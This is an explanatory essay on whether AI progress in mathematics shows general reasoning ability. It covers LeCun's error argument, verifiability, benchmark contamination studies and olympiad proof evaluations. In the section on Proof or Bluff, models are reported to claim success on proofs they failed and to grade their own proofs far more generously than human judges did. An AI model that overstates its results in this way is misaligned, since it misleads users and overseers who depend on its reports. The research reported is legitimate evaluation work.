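Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, uses this arithmetic to argue that language models are a dead end. His slides for a New York University seminar, described in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, give the probability of a correct answer as (1 − e)^n, where *n* is the number of tokens and *e* is the probability that any one of them takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. This is the formula above with *c* set to zero. In a post reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), LeCun accepted that training could reduce *e* but thought it could never remove the problem. He believed the solution was a model that does not produce its answer one token after another.

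LeCun's slides state the assumption that errors are independent, and he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might instead drift back toward the truth. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and says the dispute is over a second assumption, that the model cannot recover from an error. If a formula that allows for recovery fits real systems better, LeCun's formula describes them incorrectly.

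LeCun's assumption that every error is fatal is probably wrong for mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent on the AIME. If a typical solution has 5,000 tokens, his formula implies that only about one token in 20,000 is a fatal error. Yet these solutions contain false starts that the model later abandons, so many of its errors cannot have been fatal. Its scores also rose as its solutions grew longer, whereas the formula predicts that longer answers are less accurate unless the error rate per token, *e*, falls fast enough to compensate. The assumption fails completely in AlphaProof, because Lean rejects each invalid step and the system tries another.

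LeCun still dismisses the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence, calling it "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build models that learn from images, video, audio and other noisy data. In a debate covered by The Decoder, his opponent pointed out that language models can solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun replied that they still lacked a basic understanding of physical reality. Better error correction in proofs helps models reason for longer without a mistake, but it does not answer his objection, which is about what they know of the world.

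### From proofs to other work

Bubeck and LeCun agree that long reasoning fails unless a model can deal with its errors. Bubeck is optimistic because a model might learn to do this in mathematics and then do it everywhere. He said "we are hoping" that the ability would generalise, which is less certain than The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*.

He supported the hope by comparing models with people. He said people learn mathematics for "exactly the same reason", because it teaches logical thinking. Schools teach algebra even though most students will never need to prove a theorem.

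The comparison with people is weak evidence. The benefit to people is itself hard to measure, because those who choose to study a lot of mathematics may have been more logical to begin with. Students also learn mathematics alongside many other things. A pupil who learns to check a calculation already knows from years of experience that a wrong assumption about a friend or a bus timetable has consequences, and can recognise that the same is true in mathematics. A model in reinforcement learning may instead try millions of problems whose answers a program can grade, and learn habits that help only with such problems.

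A better defence of the premise comes from how the training works. Reinforcement learning appears mostly to strengthen habits that the base model learned from text on every subject. When R1-Zero writes "wait" and rechecks its work, it uses an ordinary word that could also introduce a correction in a legal argument. If training strengthens that habit in general, it could help in law too. The model would still need some way to notice the error. It can check an algebra solution by substituting it into the equation, but it has no such test for whether it has misjudged a negotiating partner.

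Xian Zhang of Microsoft Research Asia goes further than Bubeck. In Microsoft Research's interview *Teaching LLMs to think*, he says that models improve at broader reasoning as they learn mathematics. He lists gains in code optimisation, common-sense reasoning and the understanding of meaning, but gives no measurements. He also describes a problem that models get wrong, based on a Chinese fable about a man who cannot get a long pole through a city gate because it is too tall when held upright and too long when held sideways. The solution is to point it forward and walk through, but models consider only height and width. Zhang blames their lack of any internal picture of the physical world, and says that common-sense reasoning, unlike mathematics, draws on experience and intuition. Mathematical training might still improve common sense a little, but on his account it cannot supply that picture.

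Ryu recalled that in early 2025 ChatGPT could not reliably split the cost of a camping trip with 17 purchases among three friends, or find a good time for a call between Korea, Paris and California. Soon afterwards models could do such tasks and were also solving Olympiad problems. This fits the idea that one underlying ability improved, but both everyday tasks are small mathematical problems. Asked what had changed, Bubeck said that "a lot of things" had and that he could not single out one.

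### General methods

In Sequoia Capital's interview about the IMO result, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the host asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Neither Wei nor his colleague Noam Brown said yes. Wei answered that the team had concentrated on general ways of improving reinforcement learning, which he hoped would help in other domains. Brown said the next step was to build the work into OpenAI's other models. Both were describing wider use of the training method rather than the transfer of mathematical skill to other domains. Bubeck similarly said on the podcast that OpenAI's training techniques are very general, and that progress shows up in mathematics partly because it is easy to see there.

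The team's choices support this account. They had the model write proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean because, Wei said, people can reason informally about far more of the world than they can formalise. Brown contrasted the project with his earlier work on poker and the board game Diplomacy, where researchers spent years on systems that could each do only one thing. The core IMO team of three completed its final push in about two months, though it relied on the work of many others at the company.

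The most important part of the method may be how it rewards work that a program cannot easily grade. Sheryl Hsu, the team's third member, told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models did best on problems with one correct number to check. A written proof is harder to judge, since it can be mostly right, or right but badly explained, and she thought this made it more like the tasks people want help with. If a laboratory can train a model to write good proofs without an answer key, it may be able to do the same for legal advice or business plans. The team declined to explain its techniques in detail, so outsiders cannot tell how widely they apply.

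Proofs, however, are unusually easy to agree on. All three graders reached the same verdict on every proof in OpenAI's entry, and Wei said that readers of a poem would disagree more. Success with proofs shows that a developer can do without an answer key where experts agree about quality, but it is weaker evidence for subjects where they disagree.

Under this premise, mathematics also has a smaller role than the conclusion suggests. If the method is what spreads, mathematics is only where researchers developed and tested it. General capability might still arrive, and success in mathematics would be an early sign of it.

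### Mathematics as reasoning in general

Szegedy's case is more ambitious. In the full paper (in the conference volume *Intelligent Computer Mathematics*, ed. Benzmüller and Miller, 2020), he wrote: "Mathematical reasoning is not about mathematics per se, it is about reasoning in general." Checking a computer program and working out the consequences of a physical theory are both mathematical reasoning in his sense, as long as someone has stated the assumptions and rules precisely.

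He drew a test for general intelligence from this. Each area of mathematics has its own kinds of argument and its own intuitions, and people spend years becoming expert in just a few. A system that could learn to reason in *any* area would therefore be a convincing demonstration of artificial general intelligence, while a program built to do well in one area would be little evidence of it. The more general system could probably also learn any science "as far as it can be formalized precisely". This is a much higher standard than winning an Olympiad medal or proving one famous conjecture.

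Szegedy argued that such a system should be built through autoformalisation. People had formalised only a tiny part of mathematics, and doing the rest by hand would be far too slow: the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. A system that explored formal mathematics without human texts might develop theories that nobody else could understand. If it learned to translate human texts into formal mathematics while also learning to prove theorems, each skill would help the other, because a better prover could fill larger gaps in the arguments it was translating and a better translator would supply more statements to learn from.

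In a longer draft of the paper, dated July 2019, he warned that a system might learn from its own mistranslations and get steadily worse, or master one area of mathematics but never another. He still expected autoformalisation to enable a human-level mathematical reasoner within a decade. Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* quoted a version of that prediction and asked which humans he had in mind, since there is no single human level.

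The mathematical part of Szegedy's plan has held up well. AlphaProof learned from machine-translated statements without falling into the downward spiral he feared. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) describe "amazing progress" toward autoformalisation in 2025 and name four companies working on it (Math Inc, Harmonic, Axiom and Logical Intelligence), but note that people had still checked or corrected translations. Szegedy later moved to Morph Labs. In TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, he presents autoformalisation as a source of reliable training data for models that surpass human scientists in "specialized domains", a narrower goal than general reasoning.

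The step from mathematics to science is weak because it assumes that someone has already made the science precise. In a simple model of an epidemic, for example, the number of new infections each day is proportional to the number of infected people multiplied by the number who can still catch the disease. A perfect reasoner could use mathematics to work out when infections will peak under this model, but deciding whether people mix evenly enough for the equation to apply isn't mathematics. If the equation is wrong, the reasoner will get the wrong date. Szegedy's argument covers what follows from a scientific model, but much of a scientist's work is choosing the model and finding out whether it is true.

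The premise supports the more modest claim that such a model can speed up science as a tool. Ryu thinks ChatGPT can already do the mathematics that most physicists and chemists need, if they use existing mathematics rather than invent their own. He advised them to check the results, for example by running simulations.

### Measuring progress in "AGI time"

Bubeck said mathematics had been a "perfect benchmark" over the previous four years because everyone agrees on what a question means and on whether an answer is correct. He added that agreeing on correctness was no longer so simple for research. Ryu explained that a 300-page proof can take years to check, and that mathematicians sometimes accept a result that later turns out to be impossible to fix.

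Mathematics also provides problems that take people anything from a few seconds to a lifetime. Wei used this to describe the progress of models, in figures that he gave across his two interviews:

| Kind of problem | Time a person very good at mathematics needs |
|---|---|
| Primary-school word problem | a few seconds |
| AIME problem | about 10 minutes |
| IMO problem | about 90 minutes |
| Research result | about 1,500 hours |

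Models went from the first row to the third in about two years, a roughly thousandfold increase. The step from the third row to the last is another thousandfold, which Wei found humbling.

Bubeck calls this kind of measure "AGI time", the length of time for which an AI can imitate human thinking. By his account, models in April 2026 could match a researcher working for days or perhaps a week, whereas two years earlier they could match a high-school student thinking for a few minutes. If the trend continued, he said, systems would be able to think for weeks within a year and for years within two years. He also said he did not think anyone on the planet knew exactly how to reach weeks and months, so his forecast rests on the trend and on confidence that researchers will find a way.

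Two years is about 100 times as long as a week. If a longer project simply has more steps, a model that can work for a week must cut its rate of unrepaired errors to about a hundredth to be equally reliable over two years. Longer projects also face practical obstacles. Ryu said that one ChatGPT session could hold the equivalent of roughly 50 pages of mathematics, less than many papers and far less than the thinking behind them. He expected models to get round this as OpenAI's programming agent Codex does, by summarising earlier work and keeping the rest in files. Brown pointed out that if a model thinks about a problem for 1,500 hours, testing it on that problem takes about two months, so measuring progress will become slow.

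Using the name "AGI time" also assumes part of what the argument is meant to show. A model that can do a week's worth of mathematics has a week of AGI time only if it can also do a week's worth of most other intellectual work. When Sequoia's host asked the IMO team whether the Physics Olympiad would be harder for their model, Wei said it would, because contestants also have to do experiments.

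## The case that mathematics is an exceptional domain

Two doubts about mathematical AI are easy to confuse. Some critics hold that language models do not reason at all and only recombine text from their training data. Others accept that models reason, but only in domains that suit the way developers train them. Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, left open whether models reason when he wrote that models trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) develop strategies that "look like" reasoning to humans.

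The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the view that models only recombine text, since such models should fail at problems nobody had solved before. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions, including a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", which uses a favourite insult of the critics. A more serious doubt is that a model might reason only in some domains, in which case it could prove any number of theorems and still be poor at most other work. The strength of that doubt depends on what is unusual about mathematics.

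### Why cheap checking matters

Checking a completed sudoku takes moments, although solving it may take an hour. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some proposals are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

These examples come from Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). (He is not the Alex Wei who led OpenAI's Olympiad team.) His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability down into five properties, which a Lean proof and the diet have to very different degrees:

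| Property | Lean proof | New diet |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on which solutions are good | Yes | Partly, since some care about weight and others about long life |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes, for short proofs | No, it takes years |
| Checks can run side by side | Yes, on more computers | Only with new volunteers for each diet |
| The result closely tracks quality | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one | No, volunteers cheat and differ in other ways |
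| Solutions can be ranked by degree | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes, by the average change in health |

Jason Wei, an optimist about AI, expected that within a few years models would solve every solvable problem with all five properties. He also expected a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger at verifiable tasks than at others, and the sceptics' argument relies on this second prediction.

The word "proportional" makes the law sound more exact than it is, since nobody has measured verifiability on a scale. The main evidence for the law is that models have solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, and nearly all of those were easy to verify. But as Jason Wei notes, a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly set verifiable tests, most of the tests that models pass will be verifiable, whether or not the law is true. The better argument for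 the law is that training requires grading millions of attempts.

Karpathy described the same condition in a November 2025 post, which MarketNews reproduced. He contrasted it with the condition for ordinary software, which is that a programmer can specify the task. Nobody can write down rules for finding a good proof, but Lean can check whether a proof is correct.

### What success in mathematics can predict

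The core of the sceptical case is an argument about evidence:

1. Models became good at mathematics largely through a method that needs a cheap and reliable verifier.
2. Most valuable work has no such verifier.
3. The success of a method is a reason to expect success elsewhere only where the conditions it depends on also hold.

Conclusion: success in mathematics is little reason to expect success in most valuable work.

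The conclusion leaves open whether models will become good lawyers or managers. It says only that their theorems are no guide to this. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that models are gaining general ability ("general") and that they are gaining ability only where checking is cheap ("narrow"). A new proof should change the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(proof if general) / P(proof if narrow)

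If the proof had a 90 percent chance under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and even odds stay even. If it had only a 30 percent chance under the narrow hypothesis, even odds become three to one in favour of general ability. The argument therefore works best for people who expected machines to master mathematics anyway. Someone who thought that easy checking would not be enough to prove a famous conjecture should take the proof as some evidence against the narrow view.

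#### Using a skill where nobody can check it

One reply is that a model can learn a skill where answers are easy to check and use it where they are hard to check. *rethinking verifiability*, an essay on a personal blog, distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a programming task with test cases, from problems that can be checked only with information the model lacks when it answers. Competition mathematics is of the second kind, because the answer key is available in training but not in the exam. The model still does well in the exam, so it can use its skill without the verifier.

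This weakens the second premise. A task doesn't need its own verifier if there is a supply of similar tasks that have one, so the dispute is about how similar they must be. A new AIME problem is very similar to the old ones. A proof in ordinary language is less similar, but OpenAI's Olympiad model managed that too. A contract negotiation is less similar still, and only experiments on transfer can show whether anything learned from algebra helps with it.

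Models can also check parts of a job that they cannot check as a whole. A program can confirm that a contract defines every term it uses and that its dates are consistent, but not that the other side will sign. Jason Wei points out that people can also make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a good set of test cases. Developers can therefore make more tasks verifiable by spending money on them, but no preparation would let them quickly learn some results, such as what a diet does over ten years.

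One anecdote suggests that skills do not carry over freely. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said in a 2026 talk that models can be extremely good at code and mathematics yet "stupid" about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking is the wrong answer because the car has to be there to be washed. This is a single question, and developers can easily train a model to get it right, but a person capable of research-level mathematics would not need the training.

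Eliezer Yudkowsky's alarm about the Riemann proof is compatible with the verifiability argument. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. The verifiability argument counts against the indicator claim but not the tool claim.

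#### Marcus and the chess comparison

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, applied the argument to the Riemann proof two days after its announcement. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he pointed out that Alpöge had guided Claude for months and that they relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. He compared the proof with IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an astonishing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

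*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, spoke of a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison is only partly apt, because Deep Blue could play chess but do nothing else, whereas Claude can also draft a contract or explain a diagnosis. It is an open question whether the training that improved Claude's mathematics also improved those abilities. Not all strong mathematical results depend on the proof assistant Lean, since OpenAI's Olympiad model did not use it.

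### Choosing the question

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, so Alpöge and Claude knew exactly what they had to prove. Many other jobs begin with a vague complaint or an odd measurement, and much of the skill is in turning that into a question worth answering.

CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a commentary by a mathematician, argues that AI could have sped up the development of compressed sensing but would not have identified the right questions. Researchers developed this mathematical technique in the mid-2000s to reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. One use is in MRI scans, which used to take half an hour or more, so many children needed sedation to lie still for them. Nobody has tested the commentary's claim about AI, for example by giving a model only what researchers knew in 2000.

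Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but *The Verifier and Nature* observes that there is no checker for whether something was the right thing to wonder about, a judgement mathematicians call taste. Lean would also accept correct results of little value, and Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* warns that AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add almost nothing to knowledge.

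There is a slow way to check taste in mathematics. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, suggested in a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, a research institute, waiting five years and counting the new results that use an idea. For example, one proof introduced a technique called the polynomial method, which later proofs used so widely that its value became obvious. But a five-year check, like a diet trial, is too slow for a model to practise against millions of times.

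In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but regard solving problems as only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. When people solved a famous problem, it was a reliable sign of new insight, because they had no other way to solve it. A machine may be able to solve such problems without new insight, in which case they are a worse test of machines than they were of people.

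### Work that needs more than text

A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a model that can read and write has access to nearly everything a proof requires. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) counts this among the features that made mathematical problem-solving suitable for machine learning, along with agreement on what counts as a correct proof and a vast digital literature. AI companies put mathematics ahead of applications that lack one or more of these features.

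The gap between mathematics and other fields may therefore be partly due to where companies spent their money. That weakens the claim that other fields are out of reach, because companies can invest in those next. But the speed of progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how fast other fields would follow, because each may need data that nobody has collected yet.

In many sciences, more money cannot remove the delay in testing an idea. *The Verifier and Nature* ranks fields by how hard it is to find out whether an idea is true. Robotic chemistry laboratories may wait up to an hour for a reaction to finish, and some theories in fundamental physics concern energies that no instrument can reach. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* similarly points out that experiments ultimately decide between rival theories in physics.

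The contrast is less clear for tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully write down. Litt told Epoch AI that a mathematician's real understanding of an object is "just not contained in the text" of papers, except as a hint that students unpack by playing with the object themselves. He also depends on colleagues, and solved a problem in 2024 that he had begun thinking about in 2016 with the help of a result that other people proved only in 2023. Mathematics therefore needs both tacit knowledge and other people, yet models have become good at proofs by training on what mathematicians publish. Lack of tacit knowledge may also be a smaller obstacle in other professions than sceptics suppose, at least in those that write a lot down, though nurses and diplomats leave a much thinner record.

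### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task does not measure intelligence, because developers can buy skill. They can build knowledge of the task into a system or give it an enormous amount of practice. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, his formula is

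intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder when a task differs more from what the system has practised. A system that reaches a given level of skill with less practice scores higher.

AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems. A student who solved ten problems a day for ten years would solve 36,500, about one two-thousandth as many. If both then did equally well at an Olympiad, the student would score far higher on Chollet's measure. The comparison is rough because the student also has prior knowledge from years of ordinary life and a brain shaped by evolution, and that knowledge is hard to quantify.

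An employer may not care how much practice a model needed if the work stays the same, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model once it is trained. Learning efficiency matters more when the work changes. Litt's example is a new kind of mathematical space that Peter Scholze, one of the Fields medallists, is developing. Litt said a model could read Scholze's paper but could not "make friends" with the new objects by trying out examples until it had an intuition for them. Developers would have to train a new model for that. Karpathy likewise lists the inability to keep learning after training among the main deficits of language models. In an October 2025 interview that *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) paraphrases, he argued that larger models and reinforcement learning on more kinds of task would not be enough to fix these deficits.

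The Riemann proof suggests that Litt put the limit too low. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz describes it, starts with an idea that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 and ends with the finished result on 16 November. In those roughly six weeks, Claude helped to extend the new idea a very long way. However, an expert was guiding the work, and one case does not show that the model could have worked with the new material alone.

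### Uneven ability within mathematics

Ability in mathematics is unlikely to transfer easily to law if it does not transfer easily between branches of mathematics, and in January 2026 Litt thought it did not. He found models better than himself at proving certain inequalities, and strong wherever they could write a program to explore examples. In algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that equations define, he thought they mostly searched the literature for something close and added one or two steps of their own. He thought a graduate student with the same knowledge would have done much more.

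He suggested several causes: training problems about inequalities are easier to generate, OpenAI employs experts in optimisation, and no program will help with some of the more abstract questions. He also thought that benchmarks overstate models' ability. A person who doesn't know an intermediate result has to guess that it exists and then prove it, which takes real reasoning, whereas a model that has absorbed the literature can recall it. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told him of supporting evidence from FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, each rated for the background, execution and creativity it needed. Models did worse on problems that needed more background or longer execution, but their scores didn't correlate with the creativity ratings, so the creativity that the problems were meant to test apparently had little to do with how hard they were for models.

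Litt's assessment of where models were strong and weak was soon out of date. He had named number theory and algebraic geometry as fields where models were "just not that good". Ten months later, Claude helped to prove the central conjecture of number theory. According to Torres's summary of Tao's comments, the proof appears on a first look to draw on much of arithmetic geometry. Litt's broader point about uneven performance has held up better. In *Math 2.0*, dated October 2026, Tao still called AI's performance "extremely jagged", both within mathematics and beyond it, and noted that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even after massive computation.

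### The record of predictions

Several sceptics and forecasters committed themselves to claims that one can now check:

| Who and when | Prediction | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2024 (by his own account) | Verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other domains | Fits events so far |
| Jason Wei, July 2025 | AI would be much stronger at verifiable tasks | Fits events so far |
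| Karpathy, October 2025 | Scale and more reinforcement learning would not fix the main deficits | Open |
| Litt, January 2026 | 15 percent chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | Proof in Lean after ten months |
| Litt, January 2026 | AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously within ten years | Disputed |
| Litt, January 2026 | About 25 percent chance that AI could regularly write papers fit for the *Annals of Mathematics*, without human help, by early 2030 | Open |
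| Tao, 2026 | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | Overtaken |
| LeCun, 2026 | Language models will not reach human-level intelligence | Open |

The Millennium problems are seven mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize. Litt's forecast about them depends on the word "autonomously", so the Riemann proof does not clearly refute it, because Alpöge guided the work. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, but mathematicians dispute both the credit and the written proof. Chollet is missing from the table because his 2019 argument is about how to define what tests measure, which new theorems cannot refute.

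Specialist forecasters did no better. Understanding AI, which reported Tao's guess, also noted that superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for resolving the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as late as July and 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many of these forecasters had not updated their numbers recently.

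The forecasts that failed were about how soon AI would master mathematics, while those that predicted its success would stay mostly within verifiable work have held up or remain untested. Sceptics could defend that second view indefinitely by deciding after each new achievement that the work was verifiable, so they need to say in advance what would change their minds. A fair test would be whether AI performs well on long projects that experts had agreed beforehand were hard to check.

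Litt doubted that mathematics was exceptional. He told Epoch AI that high-quality mathematical research faced the same obstacles as any other valuable work. Models could not be creative when necessary, learn new techniques or stay with a task for six months. He thought they would more or less have to overcome these obstacles before they became very good at mathematics. If he was right, the results of 2026 suggest that models are overcoming them in other work too, which would support the indicator claim. He allowed that he might be wrong, in which case AI could advance quickly in mathematics without similar progress elsewhere.

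## Whether high test scores show reasoning

Daniel Litt suspected that benchmarks overstate the ability of language models, because a model trained on the literature can recall a result that a person would have to discover. This is a version of an objection critics have raised since 2024, that high scores in mathematics reflect memory or luck. Critics have designed tests to show this. Models did badly on several of them, but later models did well on harder ones. The claim that mathematical performance indicates progress toward general AI depends on whether the critics are right.

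Memory could produce a high score in several ways. The model may have stored the answer to the exact problem, or learned a routine that works only on problems of a familiar form. It may also know so many related results that a seemingly new problem is only a short step from one of them. Apart from memory, a flawed argument may reach the right number by luck. Each kind of test rules out only some of these explanations.

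### A new version of an old test

GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, has been public since 2021, so any later model may have seen its questions and answers in training. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect using a new set of similar problems called GSM1k. Annotators for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote its 1,205 problems without help from any language model, and the company kept them private.

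The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then tested both sets on people. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set, GSM1k, was if anything slightly easier.

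Some models did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percent, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorised part of it. Memorised answers had inflated some scores, but they did not explain most of what the models could do. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets, and even Phi-2, which lost 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems.

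Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap. Mistral is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data of its largest model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

A routine learned from GSM8K might still work on new problems in the same style. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested for such routines by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that works through the problem should do equally well on all of them. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions.

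The team also made some problems longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In the hardest version, the price also falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25 percent discount. The same call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it.

Each problem in a final set contained a detail that did not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

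| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The effect of changing names and numbers is the weakest evidence here. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it statistically significant for most models, but they concede in an appendix that it is not significant under assumptions other researchers prefer. The original score is based on only 100 problems, so a model that would get 85 percent right in the long run could easily score 80 or 90. The strongest models hardly declined. Adding clauses to a problem adds steps, so a model that makes occasional slips will do worse even if it is reasoning. The score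 of o1-preview held steady when clauses were added.

The irrelevant detail lowered every score in the table by far more than chance could explain. Textbook problems seldom include a number that the pupil doesn't need, so models may have learned to use every number they are given. That would be the kind of routine the critics describe, and a serious fault in a model that has to work with messy information. But the drop in scores does not establish the paper's broader hypothesis that the language models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues define such reasoning as taking logical steps toward a novel goal, and o1-preview did this in 77 percent of the problems that combined new numbers with an irrelevant detail.

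### Recognising a memorised test

*GSM-Symbolic* raised the possibility of contamination but could not confirm it. In July 2025, *Reasoning or Memorization?* found much more direct evidence in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by showing them only the beginning of each problem. One problem began "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?", words it could not have deduced through mathematical skill, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

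Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems in MATH-500 and 20 percent of those in the 2024 AIME. It could not do this for any problem in the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release. When shown only part of each problem, it also answered 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2 percent of those in a set published in May 2025.

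The newer problems are needed as a control because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80 percent of each problem's text, the model completed a sixth of the 2025 AIME problems, which it cannot have memorised.

There are also signs of contamination in stronger models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. They suggest contamination as a possible explanation. Outsiders can't check, because the companies that build the models don't publish their training data. A score on an old public test may therefore be too high by an unknown amount, so researchers need problems newer than the model.

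### Proofs instead of answers

Grading only the final number may reveal little about a model's reasoning, even on a new problem. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models for full proofs in *Proof or Bluff?*, using the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release in March. Each model tried every problem four times. The four judges had all been on their national olympiad teams or reached the final stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each proof out of seven points, for a maximum total of 42.

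Models that did well on the AIME almost completely failed. OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2 points and o3-mini 0.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, or about 25 percent. The best result in the current version of the paper is 12.6, from a May update of DeepSeek-R1 that the team tested later. That score is less reliable because the model came out after the problems and solutions were public, and the judges knew more about which model they were grading.

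People usually know when they cannot solve an olympiad problem, but the models almost always claimed to have succeeded. They called crucial steps trivial, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held. Some of these habits probably came from training that rewards only the final answer. In one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that the solution was all even numbers but gave its final answer as just 2, apparently because it had been trained to put a single number in the answer box.

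Petrov and colleagues also asked language models to grade the proofs. One of them, o3-mini, gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges had given them 0.9. Claims about proofs that only a model has checked therefore deserve little trust unless someone has shown that the grader is reliable.

#### The olympiad results that followed

Four months later, OpenAI claimed a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, based on five proofs that former medallists had accepted. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had "officially" reached the same standard. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Gemini's proofs.

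These results answer two objections, because the problems were new and the graders read the arguments. They also show that the failure in March was not a permanent limit of language models. The models tested then might not have been able to do the same, since both companies used more advanced systems.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on the 2026 USAMO. The best model score a year earlier had been about 25 to 30 percent. The new score comes from independent researchers, not from OpenAI or the competition's official graders. The group includes Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev, who also worked on *Proof or Bluff?*. A panel of language models graded the proofs first, and the researchers then reviewed all of them by hand because such graders have biases.

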